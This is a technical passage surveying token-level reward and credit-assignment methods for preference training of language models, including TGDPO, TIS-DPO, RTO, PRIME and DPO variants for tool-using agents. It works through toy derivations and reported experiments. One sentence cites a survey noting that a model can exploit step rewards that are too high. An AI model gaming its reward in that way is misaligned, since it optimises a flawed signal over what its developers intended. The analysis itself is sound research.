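Two other methods keep the comparison of whole responses and multiply each token's log ratio by a weight. One of them, *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), lets each token depart from the reference model by a different amount. It first trains a model with ordinary DPO and records that model's implicit token rewards r̂, then trains again with a weight of 1 + α · r̂ on each token of the preferred response and 1 − α · r̂ on each token of the rejected one. With α = 0, the method is DPO.

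The derivation optimises each token for its immediate reward alone, without any Q. The intermediate solution therefore depends on how the reward is divided among tokens, which is arbitrary. In the toy case, this solution opens with b half the time if all the reward is on the last token, and 80% of the time if an opening b earns ln 4. The derivation also leaves a normalising term for every prefix in the preference formula. Zhu and colleagues drop these terms. They argue that this can't change which policy is best, because the terms don't depend on the policy and the sigmoid always increases.

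This argument works for one comparison with one label, but not for a loss averaged over conflicting labels. If judges prefer one response eight times out of nine, training makes the whole margin, constant included, equal to ln 8, so removing a constant of 1 shifts the fitted log ratios by 1. Removing the constant is harmless in plain DPO because shaping can set every soft value to zero, but that justification fails when tokens are weighted.

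TGDPO's weights also make its preference probabilities inconsistent. Suppose the policy being trained equals DPO's optimum in the toy case and α = 0.5. TGDPO's formula then gives bb a 0.990 probability of beating aa when bb is labelled the winner, and aa a 0.289 probability of beating bb when aa is labelled the winner. These probabilities add up to 1.28 rather than 1 because the weights add a bonus to the margin whichever response is labelled the winner. TGDPO therefore changes the weighting, and through it the optimum, without a consistent preference model behind the change. The bonus also lowers the loss automatically, so a faster fall in the loss isn't evidence that the model has learned the preferences better.

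TGDPO performs better on benchmarks than its derivation would suggest. Across four combinations of model and preference data, its win rate was 1.7 to 6.2 points higher than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 to 4.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, it gained up to 7.5 points in three cases and lost 1.3 in the fourth. It was also less sensitive to overtraining. When Zhu and colleagues continued DPO until its loss stopped falling, its Arena-Hard win rate dropped from 30.4% to 17.9%, while TGDPO reached 34.3% at that point. TGDPO uses token rewards from a finished DPO model, so part of the benefit may come from using the same preferences twice.

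TIS-DPO, by Liu and colleagues, weights each token by comparing its probability under two models, one trained to favour preferred responses and the other to favour rejected ones. Liu and colleagues argue that every next token in an ideal data set would have the same expected reward, and that importance sampling can correct real data towards that ideal. In a preferred response, a token's weight rises from 0.61 to 4.48 as the ratio of its probability under the first model to that under the second increases. In a rejected response, the weight falls from 1.65 to 0.22 as the ratio increases, so a token with the highest ratio counts about twenty times as much in a preferred response as in a rejected one.

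Liu and colleagues describe the TIS-DPO loss as TDPO with token weights, but the KL terms differ. TDPO adds the forward KL of the preferred response to the margin, while TIS-DPO subtracts a KL divergence whose first argument is the trained policy. They differ because TIS-DPO uses the advantage under the trained policy instead of the reference policy. With all weights equal to 1, the TIS-DPO policy that fits the toy preferences opens with b with probability 0.79, compared with 0.625 for DPO and 0.483 for TDPO. Like a KL penalty placed in the loss, TIS-DPO leaves out the later penalties. So TIS-DPO changes the optimum even when all weights are 1, and the label-dependent weights change it again.

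In the experiments, the weights mattered far more than the KL terms. The best version of TIS-DPO trains its two models with DPO, one of them on reversed labels. On a Llama 2 7B model trained with safety preferences, it produced 96.7% safe responses, compared with 74.4% for DPO. Removing the KL terms lowered this only to 95.3%, but equal weights lowered it to 74.9%, close to DPO's score, and random weights to 21%. Helpfulness scores barely changed, and in Nguyen and colleagues' tests on general benchmarks, TIS-DPO led DPO by only 0.4 and 0.6 points.

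## If the optimum stays the same, what does a dense token reward gain?

Developers can take token values from a trained DPO model and give them to PPO as rewards, instead of changing DPO's loss. PPO normally receives the learned reward only at the last token, while a dense reward is spread over many tokens. If each complete response gets the same total reward as before, the KL-regularised objective and its optimum don't change. Any gain must then come from faster or steadier training.

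### A head start for the value network

Suppose potential-based shaping adds Φ(su) − Φ(s) to each token's reward, with Φ zero at the prompt and at every finished response, and rewards are not discounted. The terms from which PPO builds its advantages become

δₜ = rₜ + [ V̂(sₜ₊₁) + Φ(sₜ₊₁) ] − [ V̂(sₜ) + Φ(sₜ) ]

PPO with a shaped reward and value estimate V̂ computes the same advantages as PPO with the original reward and value estimate V̂ + Φ. Shaping therefore helps in the same way as improving the value network, and it has no benefit once the network is accurate.

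The gain depends on how much PPO relies on the value network. At λ = 1, Φ can only reduce noise, while at λ = 0.95 a good Φ can help a lot with the early tokens of a long response.

The toy case shows this most clearly at λ = 0 with an untrained value network that outputs zero everywhere. If all the reward comes at the last token, the first token gets no credit. If we add DPO's implicit token rewards and subtract their total at the end, an opening b gets 0.223 and an opening a gets −0.288, so training favours b from the first step, whereas the exact gradient starts by favouring a. The implicit rewards favour the right token because they reflect what the optimal policy, not the reference model, would write next. A bad Φ would push training towards the wrong token just as directly until the value network learned to cancel it.

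### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong and colleagues put this idea into practice in Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They first train a model π_DPO on the comparisons, then run PPO from the reference model with a reward at every token:

β₁ log( π_DPO(yₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ) ) − β₂ log( π(yₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ) )

The last token also receives β₃ · r(x, y), where r(x, y) is an ordinary reward model's score for the whole response. The first term is DPO's implicit token reward, rescaled, and the second is the usual KL penalty. In the main experiments, β₁ = 0.05, β₂ = 0.01 and β₃ = 1. Zhong and colleagues include the whole-response score because it keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

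### Counting the same reward twice

Adding DPO's token rewards to a final reward changes the optimal policy. In the toy case, the implicit token rewards of each response sum to r(x, y) − ln 2, so adding them at full weight to the final reward gives 2r(x, y) − ln 2. The constant doesn't affect the policy, but doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. The weights of aa, ab, ba and bb become 0.25, 1, 0.45 and 12.8, and bb's probability rises from 0.40 to 12.8/14.5, or 0.88.

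| Reward given to PPO | Total for a response | KL coefficient | Probability of bb | Average reward r | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | r | 1 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.59 |
| DPO token rewards only | r − ln 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.59 |
| Both, at full weight | 2r − ln 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| Both, with DPO's total subtracted at the end | r | 1 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.59 |
| Both, at full weight | 2r − ln 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.59 |

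The policy in the third row gets nearly twice the reward of the optimum, but its net score under the original objective is 0.18, below the reference model's 0.31. An experimenter who looked only at reward would credit the dense signal with a gain that a smaller KL coefficient could have produced.

RTO's main settings raise the scale by less. Its DPO model used a β of 0.1, so a weight of 0.05 adds about half the reward that DPO learned. If that reward matches r, the total is 1.5 times r, which has the same effect as lowering the KL coefficient from 0.01 to about 0.0067. In the toy case, a factor of 1.5 would raise bb to 0.69. The real effect is harder to calculate because the two rewards differ and the PPO code normalises rewards.

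### Do RTO's experiments control for this?

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks, first adjusted for length or style and then unadjusted. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, adjusted | Arena-Hard, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.40 | 12.23 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
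| SimPO | 25.46 | 20.20 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 12.89 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| Semi-RTO: token rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.17 | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| DDPO: token rewards moved to the last token | 21.09 | 13.06 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| RS-PPO: token rewards kept, their total subtracted at the end | 27.52 | 21.69 | 19.2 | 19.9 |

RTO's adjusted scores are 7.5 points higher than PPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points higher on Arena-Hard, but the comparison changes several things at once. RTO has a larger total reward, and its reward model has 1 billion parameters, while PPO's has 8 billion. The value networks also differ because they start from these reward models, and the two methods use different learning rates.

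The last two rows of the table are much more informative. DDPO has the same total reward and KL coefficient as RTO, and therefore the same optimum, yet RTO beats it by 5.9 and 7.2 adjusted points. DDPO also does worse than PPO on Arena-Hard, so a larger total reward can't by itself explain RTO's lead. RS-PPO removes the extra total reward and stays within 1.5 points of RTO on every measure. Together, these controls make it unlikely that a weaker effective KL penalty explains most of the gain.

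The experiments don't include PPO with the 1-billion-parameter reward model and no token rewards, which would be the exact counterpart of RS-PPO. The training curves also plot reward but not divergence from the reference model, so we can't tell whether RTO gets more reward at the same divergence or moves further from the reference model in the same number of steps. All the PPO runs used λ = 0.95, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. If the dense reward mainly makes up for a poor value network, repeating the RTO and DDPO runs at λ = 1 should narrow the gap between them.

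RTO also reached PPO's performance with about one eighth of the data and kept improving with more data after PPO levelled off. We would expect both results from a better-informed value estimate, although the same differences in reward models may also contribute.

In a smaller experiment on Reddit summaries, RTO's target doubled DPO's log ratios, as in the toy case, because it used DPO's token rewards with β₁ = 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to DPO's in 61% of comparisons, which could partly reflect that doubling. It also preferred them in 67% of comparisons with the delayed version, which had the same total reward as RTO. Each percentage comes from 100 comparisons, so its standard error is about 5 points.

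### Sharing out a finished score

RTO needs a DPO model, but the ordinary reward model also contains information about tokens. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much the network draws on each token when it computes the final score. The method averages these weights over the last layer's attention heads, rescales them to add up to 1, and gives each token a share of the score equal to its weight.

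Their first formula adds these shares to the original reward at the last token, which doubles the total. Chan and colleagues argue that this is potential-based shaping and so leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But their Φ equals the full score at the end of a response instead of zero. Without a KL penalty, doubling every total doesn't change the optimal policy, but with one it has the effect shown above. Their second formula mixes the two rewards in proportions that add up to 1, so the total stays the same, as it does in the experiments.

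Redistributing the reward can change what PPO learns even when the total stays the same. PPO credits each token only with rewards from that token onwards, on the assumption that earlier rewards can't depend on it. Attention-based redistribution breaks this assumption because an early token receives a share of the final score, which depends on later tokens. Suppose we split each toy reward equally between the two tokens. The second token then gets credit for only half the reward it produces. With λ = 1, PPO would converge to a policy that chooses b after an opening b with probability 0.31 instead of 0.64, and produces bb with probability 0.18 instead of 0.40. DPO's token rewards avoid this problem because each depends only on the prefix and the token.

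Chan and colleagues compared attention shares with the usual final reward and with an equal split, using PPO in each case. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task and model | Attention shares | Final reward only | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries, GPT-J 6B | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

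On film reviews, training with attention shares matched the highest reward of the final-reward runs in fewer than half as many steps. In dialogue, equal shares produced most of the gain even though they contain no information about which tokens mattered, so moving reward earlier can evidently help by itself. When the researchers forced longer reviews, training on the final reward often collapsed, while all the dense versions stayed stable.

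This work controls for divergence better than RTO does. All methods had the same KL target, and attention shares led to higher reward at almost every divergence. The value network's loss was also much lower with attention shares, which fits the idea that dense rewards help by making values easier to estimate. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred the model trained with attention shares to the final-reward model in 69.3% of comparisons.

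Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the whole score. A false claim in an otherwise good answer therefore earns a positive reward. *RED* (2024), another method that redistributes a response's score over its tokens, also reports consistent improvements over sparse rewards in question answering and summarisation.

### Sentences before tokens

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing a noisy score directly among tokens can amplify the noise, because people judge claims and sentences. Its method first divides the score among sentences. To set the shares, it rewrites each sentence in several ways, measures how the reward model's score changes, and applies a formula from bargaining theory that keeps any sentence from being ignored. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, and the shares add up to the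 original score.

The experiments used a Gemma 2 9B model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. S2T-RLHF won 51.5% of comparisons against attention shares and lost 38.0%, with the rest ties. It won 54.5% and lost 35.4% against a version that divides the score only among sentences, and won 48.6% and lost 41.6% against a version that refines only at the token level. In stress tests with higher learning rates, the token-only version was the most prone to early instability.

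These comparisons don't separate the effect of credit assignment from the effect of moving away from the reference model. Late in training, S2T-RLHF had the highest reward and the highest divergence, followed on both measures by the token-only version, the sentence-only version and ordinary RLHF. (Elsewhere the paper describes the token-only version as the one that drifts more.) It is more useful to compare the sentence-only and token-only versions earlier in training, when the sentence-only version earned more reward with less divergence.

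Preserving the total also does not guarantee that training settles on the same policy. In practice, Chen and colleagues use the shares to reweight the response's advantage at each token, and clip the result. Those weights depend on the whole response, so they can change the policy that training reaches, as GRPO's division by length can.

### Updating the token rewards during training

A DPO model trained once on old responses may become unreliable as the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) presents PRIME, a method that keeps the reward model up to date. PRIME is designed for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer.

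PRIME trains a second language model π_φ to predict whether a response is correct. A logistic function turns DPO's log ratio into the predicted probability, which gives each token an implicit reward without labels for individual steps. At every training step, PRIME samples four responses per prompt, checks them, updates π_φ on the results, and then trains the policy. A token's advantage combines the response's correctness relative to the other responses with the sum of the token rewards from that point on.

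Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with RLOO, which used only the correctness of the answer as its reward. Both started from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 28.8 on seven benchmarks. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 and RLOO 36.9. PRIME reached RLOO's training reward in 40% of the steps, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. It also improved results when combined with REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO. PRIME did worse when its reward model was kept fixed instead of being updated.

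A weaker effective KL penalty can't explain these results, because the KL coefficient was zero in every run. But the comparison changes the total reward as well as its distribution over tokens, and there is no counterpart to DDPO that gives PRIME's token rewards all at once at the end. PRIME also subtracts the other responses' average token reward from each remaining token. The subtraction adds up over the length of the response, so it isn't a neutral baseline. If the average is 0.01, each extra token lowers the total reward by 0.01.

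Without a KL penalty, scaling the reward doesn't change the optimum, but errors in the token rewards can. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that summing imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets a model exploit steps whose rewards are too high. Updating the reward model on the policy's own responses may correct such errors. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) still cites poor generalisation under changed conditions as a reason to make implicit rewards more faithful before relying on them.

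### When each token has a known score

In some tasks, the score of each token is known in advance. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) uses such tasks to study how to turn scores into an update. The method (TPO) samples a group of candidates, standardises their scores, and gives each candidate a target probability proportional to p_old · exp(u), where u is its standardised score and p_old is its probability under the policy that sampled it. TPO then trains the policy to match this target distribution, which solves the KL-regularised problem restricted to the sampled candidates, with the old policy as the reference.

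When rewards arrive at every token, TPO samples eight possible next tokens at each prefix and compares them. In the main test, a small Transformer learned to reverse a sequence of ten tokens. DG is another recent policy-gradient method. GRPO also compares candidate tokens in the first two rows, and in the last row both GRPO and TPO compare whole responses.

| Reward | Measure | TPO | GRPO | PPO | DG |
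|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens correct, vocabulary of 16 | Steps to 1% error | 102 | 148 | 259 | 393 |
| Correct tokens before the first mistake, copying task, vocabulary of 2 | Steps to 1% error | 295 | never | never | 439 |
| Only a perfect answer counts, vocabulary of 2 | Final error (%) | 7.4 | 50.4 | over 95 | over 95 |

Within each row the reward is the same, so TPO's advantage comes from its update rule. PPO's results show the value of a dense reward more clearly. With a vocabulary of 2 and partial credit, PPO cut its error on the reversal task to 1% of tokens by step 872, but it learned almost nothing when only perfect answers counted. Both rewards have the same best answer, but partial credit adds information rather than just redistributing the final score, since an answer with nine of ten tokens correct earns 0.9 instead of 0.

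If all the reward in the toy case came at the end, comparing tokens by their immediate rewards would score both opening tokens zero, and the target would leave their probabilities at 0.5. With unstandardised soft advantages as the scores, the target would give the opening b its optimal probability of 0.625. Token-level comparison therefore needs a score that accounts for future rewards. Without one, Kaddour returns to comparing whole responses, including in the experiments on language models with billions of parameters.

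### Is it harder to learn from whole-response labels?

Zhong and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect large savings from token rewards. Suppose the vocabulary has A tokens and every response has H tokens. A response's reward is its log probability under a strong model π*, and a token's reward is that token's log probability under π*. Some response has probability at least A^(−ξ), where ξ is much smaller than H. The learner searches for the best response by trying responses and seeing either the total reward or every token's reward for each one.

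A learner that sees only the total reward for each response may have to try all A^H responses. With token rewards, it can abandon a prefix as soon as the prefix's probability drops below A^(−ξ), because further tokens can only lower that probability. Zhong and colleagues conclude that A^(ξ+1) tries are then enough, or A^H if that is smaller.

Their count leaves out a factor of up to H. With two tokens, ten steps and a best response of probability 0.6, they allow four tries, but an unlucky learner can choose the wrong token at each of the ten steps. The corrected bound of H · A^(ξ+1) is still exponentially smaller than A^H when ξ is small.

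The assumptions matter more than this slip. The token rewards here are log probabilities, which already reflect how good the continuations are. If the same totals all fell on the last token, seeing every token's reward would not help. RTO also has to estimate such rewards with DPO from comparisons of whole responses, so the proposition shows the value of information that RTO's data contain only indirectly.

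A second theorem covers learning from stored comparisons. It assumes that the token reward is a linear function of known features, and it uses deliberately pessimistic reward estimates, which the practical algorithm doesn't use. The policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, provided that the comparisons cover the features of the optimal policy's tokens. Comparisons can't provide this coverage if each pair of prefix and token has its own feature, as in a table, because they never determine how to divide a sequence's total reward among its tokens.

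Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a very different conclusion. They compare process supervision, which labels every step, with outcome supervision, which labels only the whole. Their method fits a step reward to the totals by least squares and then applies any algorithm designed for step rewards. For a policy π, the error in its estimated average reward is at most of order

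H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

where n is the number of labelled trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often π and the policy that generated the data reach any state and take any action there. The theorem requires the true reward to be among the candidates and the trajectories to be independent samples from one policy. Under these conditions, outcome labels need at most polynomially more data than step labels as the number of steps grows.

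The proof relies on many trajectories passing through the same state. If a fitted reward were wrong about what happens before or after a shared state, the errors couldn't cancel in every combination of beginnings and endings, so they would show up in the totals. Text doesn't allow such combinations, because each prefix can be reached in only one way. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions then reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. In the toy case, the optimal policy writes bb eight times as often as the reference model, so C is 8 by either measure. For a policy that makes each of 1,000 tokens twice as likely, C is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem still applies, but its guarantee is useless at that ratio. The guarantee is more useful for a robot that can reach the same position by many routes.

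The two results are compatible because Jia and colleagues assume that the data already cover good behaviour, whereas Zhong and colleagues' learner has to find it. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this reading by proving that an exponential gap between outcome and step feedback can arise when the learner must gather its own data. RLHF lies between these cases because the reference model already writes many reasonable responses but may rarely write the best ones.

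Jia and colleagues also show that using any policy's advantage function as the step reward gives the same optimal policy as the original reward, while using a Q-function can give a worse one. For text, the advantages along a response add up to its reward minus a constant for the prompt, so replacing the original reward with them doesn't change the optimal policy, even under a KL penalty. Adding them to the original reward would double its scale again. Q-values count the full expected outcome at every token. If the estimated chance of success stays at 90%, a 10-token answer collects about 9 and a 100-token answer about 90, so the policy learns to write longer answers.

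They suggest that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. The RTO and DDPO runs fit this view, since both used the same comparisons and differed only in when PPO received the reward. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced the kind of reward model that PRIME uses, adds evidence from mathematics. Its model was trained on outcome labels alone, and further training on step labels did not improve it.

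## What happens when the transcript contains text the model did not write?

In a chat reply, the policy writes everything after the prompt. An agent's transcript also contains search results, program output, users' answers and messages from other models. The policy doesn't choose these environment tokens and often can't predict them, so the transition from a tool call to the tool's reply is random. A turn is everything the policy writes between two replies. Within a turn, each token still leads to only one prefix, so we can treat the turn as a single action or treat each token as an action. At the replies, however, the soft values no longer cancel, and DPO may not target the optimal policy.

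### The luck term

With random replies, the causal backup puts the average E[V(s′)] where V(su) stood in the derivation of DPO, so the reward at one step is

r(s, a) = β log( π_opt(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s) − E[ V(s′) ]

When we add these rewards along a transcript, the soft values leave a remainder at each reply:

R = V(x) + Σ β log( π_opt(yₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ) ) + Σ ( V(s′) − E[ V(s′) ] )

where the first sum runs over the policy's tokens and the second over the environment's replies. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive this equation for agents that use tools. The second sum is luck. It averages zero over the replies a call could have received, but it is rarely zero in a single transcript. Two transcripts with the same prompt share V(x), which cancels when we compare them, but their luck generally differs.

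We can treat the earlier gamble as a tool call. The reward is 0 if the model doesn't call the tool. If it does, the reward is +5 with probability 0.1 and −5 with probability 0.9. The reference model calls the tool half the time, and β = 1. The correct policy calls it with probability 0.018, as before, and the soft value of the prompt is −0.675.

| Transcript | Soft value of prompt | Implicit reward of the policy's tokens | Luck | Total reward |
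|---|---|---|---|---|
| No call | −0.675 | 0.675 | 0 | 0 |
| Call, win | −0.675 | −3.325 | 9 | 5 |
| Call, loss | −0.675 | −3.325 | −1 | −5 |

DPO's formula includes the implicit rewards but not the luck. At the correct policy, calling has an implicit reward 4 lower than not calling, so the formula predicts that a judge will prefer a winning call to no call 1.8% of the time. A judge who follows the actual rewards prefers the winning call 99.3% of the time. The correct policy therefore fits the comparisons badly, and training moves away from it.

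This problem is easy to miss because the environment's probabilities cancel. Xiong and colleagues show that if we put the probability of the whole transcript into DPO's loss, the true probability of each tool reply appears under both the trained policy and the reference model, so it drops out of the ratio. We can then compute the loss without knowing these probabilities, but they still affect the reward.

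### Three answers to the same gamble

Suppose we mask the environment tokens, so that they don't count in the loss, and compare each call with the transcript that has no call. Winning and losing calls contain the same policy tokens, so they get the same score. The judge prefers the call with probability σ(5) = 0.993 after a win and σ(−5) = 0.007 after a loss, which averages 0.1 · 0.993 + 0.9 · 0.007 = 0.105. The score that minimizes the loss makes DPO's predicted preference for a call equal to this average. Because the reference model calls half the time and β = 1, that predicted preference equals the policy's probability of calling, so the policy calls with probability 0.105. Comparisons between two calls don't affect this result, because their scores cancel.

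The value was also 0.105 in the original gamble for an agent that acts as if it had seen the outcome before betting, and the judge likewise chooses after seeing the outcome.

Suppose we train on the tool's reply as if the policy had written it. DPO can then fit every comparison exactly by changing both the probability of a call and the predicted probability of each reply. If the reference model predicts wins and losses at their true rates, the result is the trajectory-level model of the original gamble, which weights each transcript by the exponential of its reward. The policy therefore calls the tool with probability 0.937 and, after a call, gives a winning reply a probability near 1.

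The unmasked calculation uses the reference model's probability of a win, not the tool's true odds. If that probability were 0.5, the policy would call the tool 98.7% of the time, and at 0.001, 13.4% of the time.

The unmasked solution is a valid distribution over transcripts, but an agent can't produce it through its actions alone. *Stateful CARS* (2026) illustrates this with a method for sampling agent transcripts that satisfy a rule. When tools are random, its exact sampler must draw both the agent's actions and the tools' outcomes from reweighted probabilities, so it can't run online in a deployment that doesn't control those outcomes.

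Masking the tool's output stops training from treating it as something the model controls, but the preference labels still depend partly on luck. A judge tends to prefer the transcript that earned more, but once the gap is large, widening it further barely changes the judge's choice. The table compares the probabilities of calling the tool for three sets of payoffs.

| Outcomes of a call | Correct policy | DPO, replies masked | DPO, replies trained on |
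|---|---|---|---|
| +5 (10%) or −5 (90%) | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.937 |
| +1 (99%) or −1,000 (1%) | 0.0001 | 0.724 | 0.729 |
| +500 (10%) or −5 (90%) | nearly 1 | 0.106 | nearly 1 |

A comparison counts as won or lost regardless of how large the difference is. Masking therefore hardly helps in the second row, where a catastrophe counts as one loss, and masked DPO is far too cautious in the third, where a huge win counts as one win.

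Two-stage RLHF avoids both errors in principle. A reward model that takes the outcome as input can learn rewards of 5, −5 and 0 from the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning then runs the tool many times, so it trains the policy on the average reward of a call, which is −4, and the policy learns to call the tool with probability 0.018. DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimum when the policy writes all the text, but their optima differ in this example because the tool writes part of it.

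### When does a tool keep the simple case?

The luck term is zero when the transcript so far allows only one reply. Xiong and colleagues make this argument for code interpreters, whose output is determined by the code the model wrote. Their method, M-DPO, is DPO with the environment tokens masked, and they state that it is valid only for deterministic replies. For replies from users or other language models, they suggest, as future work, training a value network, estimating the luck term from samples and including it in the loss as a margin. In the gamble, the right margin would change the implicit difference from −4 to 5 after a win and −5 after a loss, so the correct policy would fit the comparisons exactly.

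The condition requires the transcript to determine the tool's output. An interpreter fails it if the code draws random numbers without a fixed seed, reads the clock, uses a changing website or runs into an unpredictable time limit. A database that always answers the same query in the same way also fails it if its contents appear nowhere in the transcript, because the model can't predict the answer. Suppose one database in ten contains the prize. Comparing two transcripts that used the same database doesn't help, since calling it still beats not calling it in about a tenth of the pairs, and a model trained with masked DPO still calls it with probability 0.105.

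Masking a tool's output matters even when the tool is deterministic, because the reference model may not predict that output. Suppose calling the tool always earns a reward of 2 and not calling it earns 0, but the reference model gives the tool's reply a probability of only 0.1. Without masking, training can fit the judge's preferences by raising the probability of a call from 0.5 to 0.88. It can fit them equally well by leaving that probability at 0.5 and raising the predicted probability of the reply to 0.74, which teaches the model to predict the tool's text but not to call the tool more often.

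Xiong and colleagues compared the two versions on math problems, letting models run Python over up to six rounds. The table gives average accuracy on grade-school and competition problems.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO, unmasked | M-DPO, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 61.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 61.9 | 64.0 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.6 | 69.2 | 70.4 |

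Masking scores 1.2 to 2.4 points higher. Since the replies were almost all deterministic, avoiding optimism can't explain much of this gain. Xiong and colleagues point to badly written code that produces long, strange output, which an unmasked model must learn to predict. Other choices mattered as much. For example, M-DPO with Gemma 1.1 averaged only 64.0 when they kept the reference model fixed instead of updating it each round.

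### Preference losses for many turns

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) diagnose the problem differently in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. They argue that DPO fails over several turns because the normalising term Z(s) depends on the current state and so can't cancel. This is a problem only when the replies the model receives are random, and what remains after cancellation is then the effect of chance in those replies.

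Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, instead of changes in its choices at each state. The normalising constant is then the same everywhere. DMPO also divides each transcript's reward by a factor that depends on its length, so that the constant cancels between transcripts of different lengths. The loss is masked DPO with a weight on each turn. If T is the number of turns, counted from t = 0, the weight is

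φ(t, T) = γᵗ · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

With γ = 0.9 and three turns, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30, so earlier decisions count more. The weights don't remove the effect of luck. In the gamble, every transcript has only one turn, whose weight is 1, so DMPO gives the same 0.105 as masked DPO.

The derivation also assumes that a policy can produce any pattern of visits, including one with more wins than the tool's odds allow. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the transitions may make this ideal pattern impossible. They conclude that "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective" in general multi-turn dynamic environments, and call DMPO a good approximation. *SDPO* (2025) objects to DMPO's use of the Bradley–Terry model and to its length normalisation, which has no justification apart from making the constant cancel. DMPO is still used, for example in *LiteCoder-Terminal*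 (2026), which applies it to agents that work in a terminal.

Shi and colleagues' conclusion is too pessimistic if numerical rewards are available. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces REFUEL, a method in which the current policy continues a conversation twice from the same point and a reward model scores both finished conversations. REFUEL then fits the difference in log ratios to the difference in rewards by least squares. The best least-squares prediction is the average, so luck cancels out over many samples. In the gamble, the reward difference is 5 a tenth of the time and −5 otherwise, so it averages −4, which gives the correct probability of 0.018.

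Gao and colleagues tested REFUEL on conversations in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the user. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL did better than models trained with methods such as DPO, and beat the 70-billion-parameter model in long dialogues. But REFUEL also trains on conversations the current policy produced, while the usual DPO set-up trains only on the last turn of stored conversations, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from averaging out luck.

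Least squares can give wrong values under random transitions when a method applies it to a Bellman equation at each step, comparing the value of a choice with the value of the one state that followed. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) both do this and rely on deterministic transitions, which make the equation hold along every transcript. In the gamble, even the correct values leave an error of 9 after a win and −1 after a loss, for an average squared error of 9. Training can lower that error by pulling the correct values after a win and a loss towards each other. *ShiQ* states in a footnote that its results generally hold for random transitions too, but its equations would then need an average over next states.

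Another option is to assume that judges compare regret, meaning how much worse each decision was than the best available one, instead of the reward that happened to follow. The luck term would then not appear.

### Masking in reinforcement learning

The case for masking is simpler when the policy learns from its own attempts. A transcript's probability is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and only the policy's depend on the network's parameters. Hence

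∇ log p(τ) = Σ ∇ log π(yₜ|sₜ), summed over the policy's tokens only

Masking gives exactly this gradient, and sampling replies from the real tool averages over the tool's randomness. Without the mask, training also changes the model's predictions of the tool's text, raising the probability of text that came before high rewards. If the network were a table with separate entries for each prefix, this wouldn't affect its actions, because the real tool still supplies the replies. In a real network, the same parameters predict replies and choose actions, so the unwanted updates can damage both. The mask must also cover KL penalties and importance ratios, since a change in the probability the model assigns to a search result isn't a change in the policy.

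*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, requires masking. It advises programmers to build the mask segment by segment as the transcript grows, and to stop the run if the mask's length is wrong or no policy tokens remain.

Experiments on search agents mostly support the rule. *Search-R1* (2025) reports that masking made training steadier and improved results for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), masking raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average on seven question-answering tests from 34.5 to 36.1, with gains on five tests and identical scores on the other two. The effect was larger in *Tool-Star* (2025), where the reward of a 3-billion-parameter model using several tools, including search and Python, quickly fell to −1 without masking. The paper contrasts this with earlier single-tool results and suggests that feedback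 from several tools makes training less stable.

Randomness in the external text can't fully explain these gains from masking. In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes its own "search results" from memory, so the policy generates every token, and masking the results removes part of the true gradient. Masking still improved performance. Leaving long passages of factual text out of the loss may help regardless of who wrote them.

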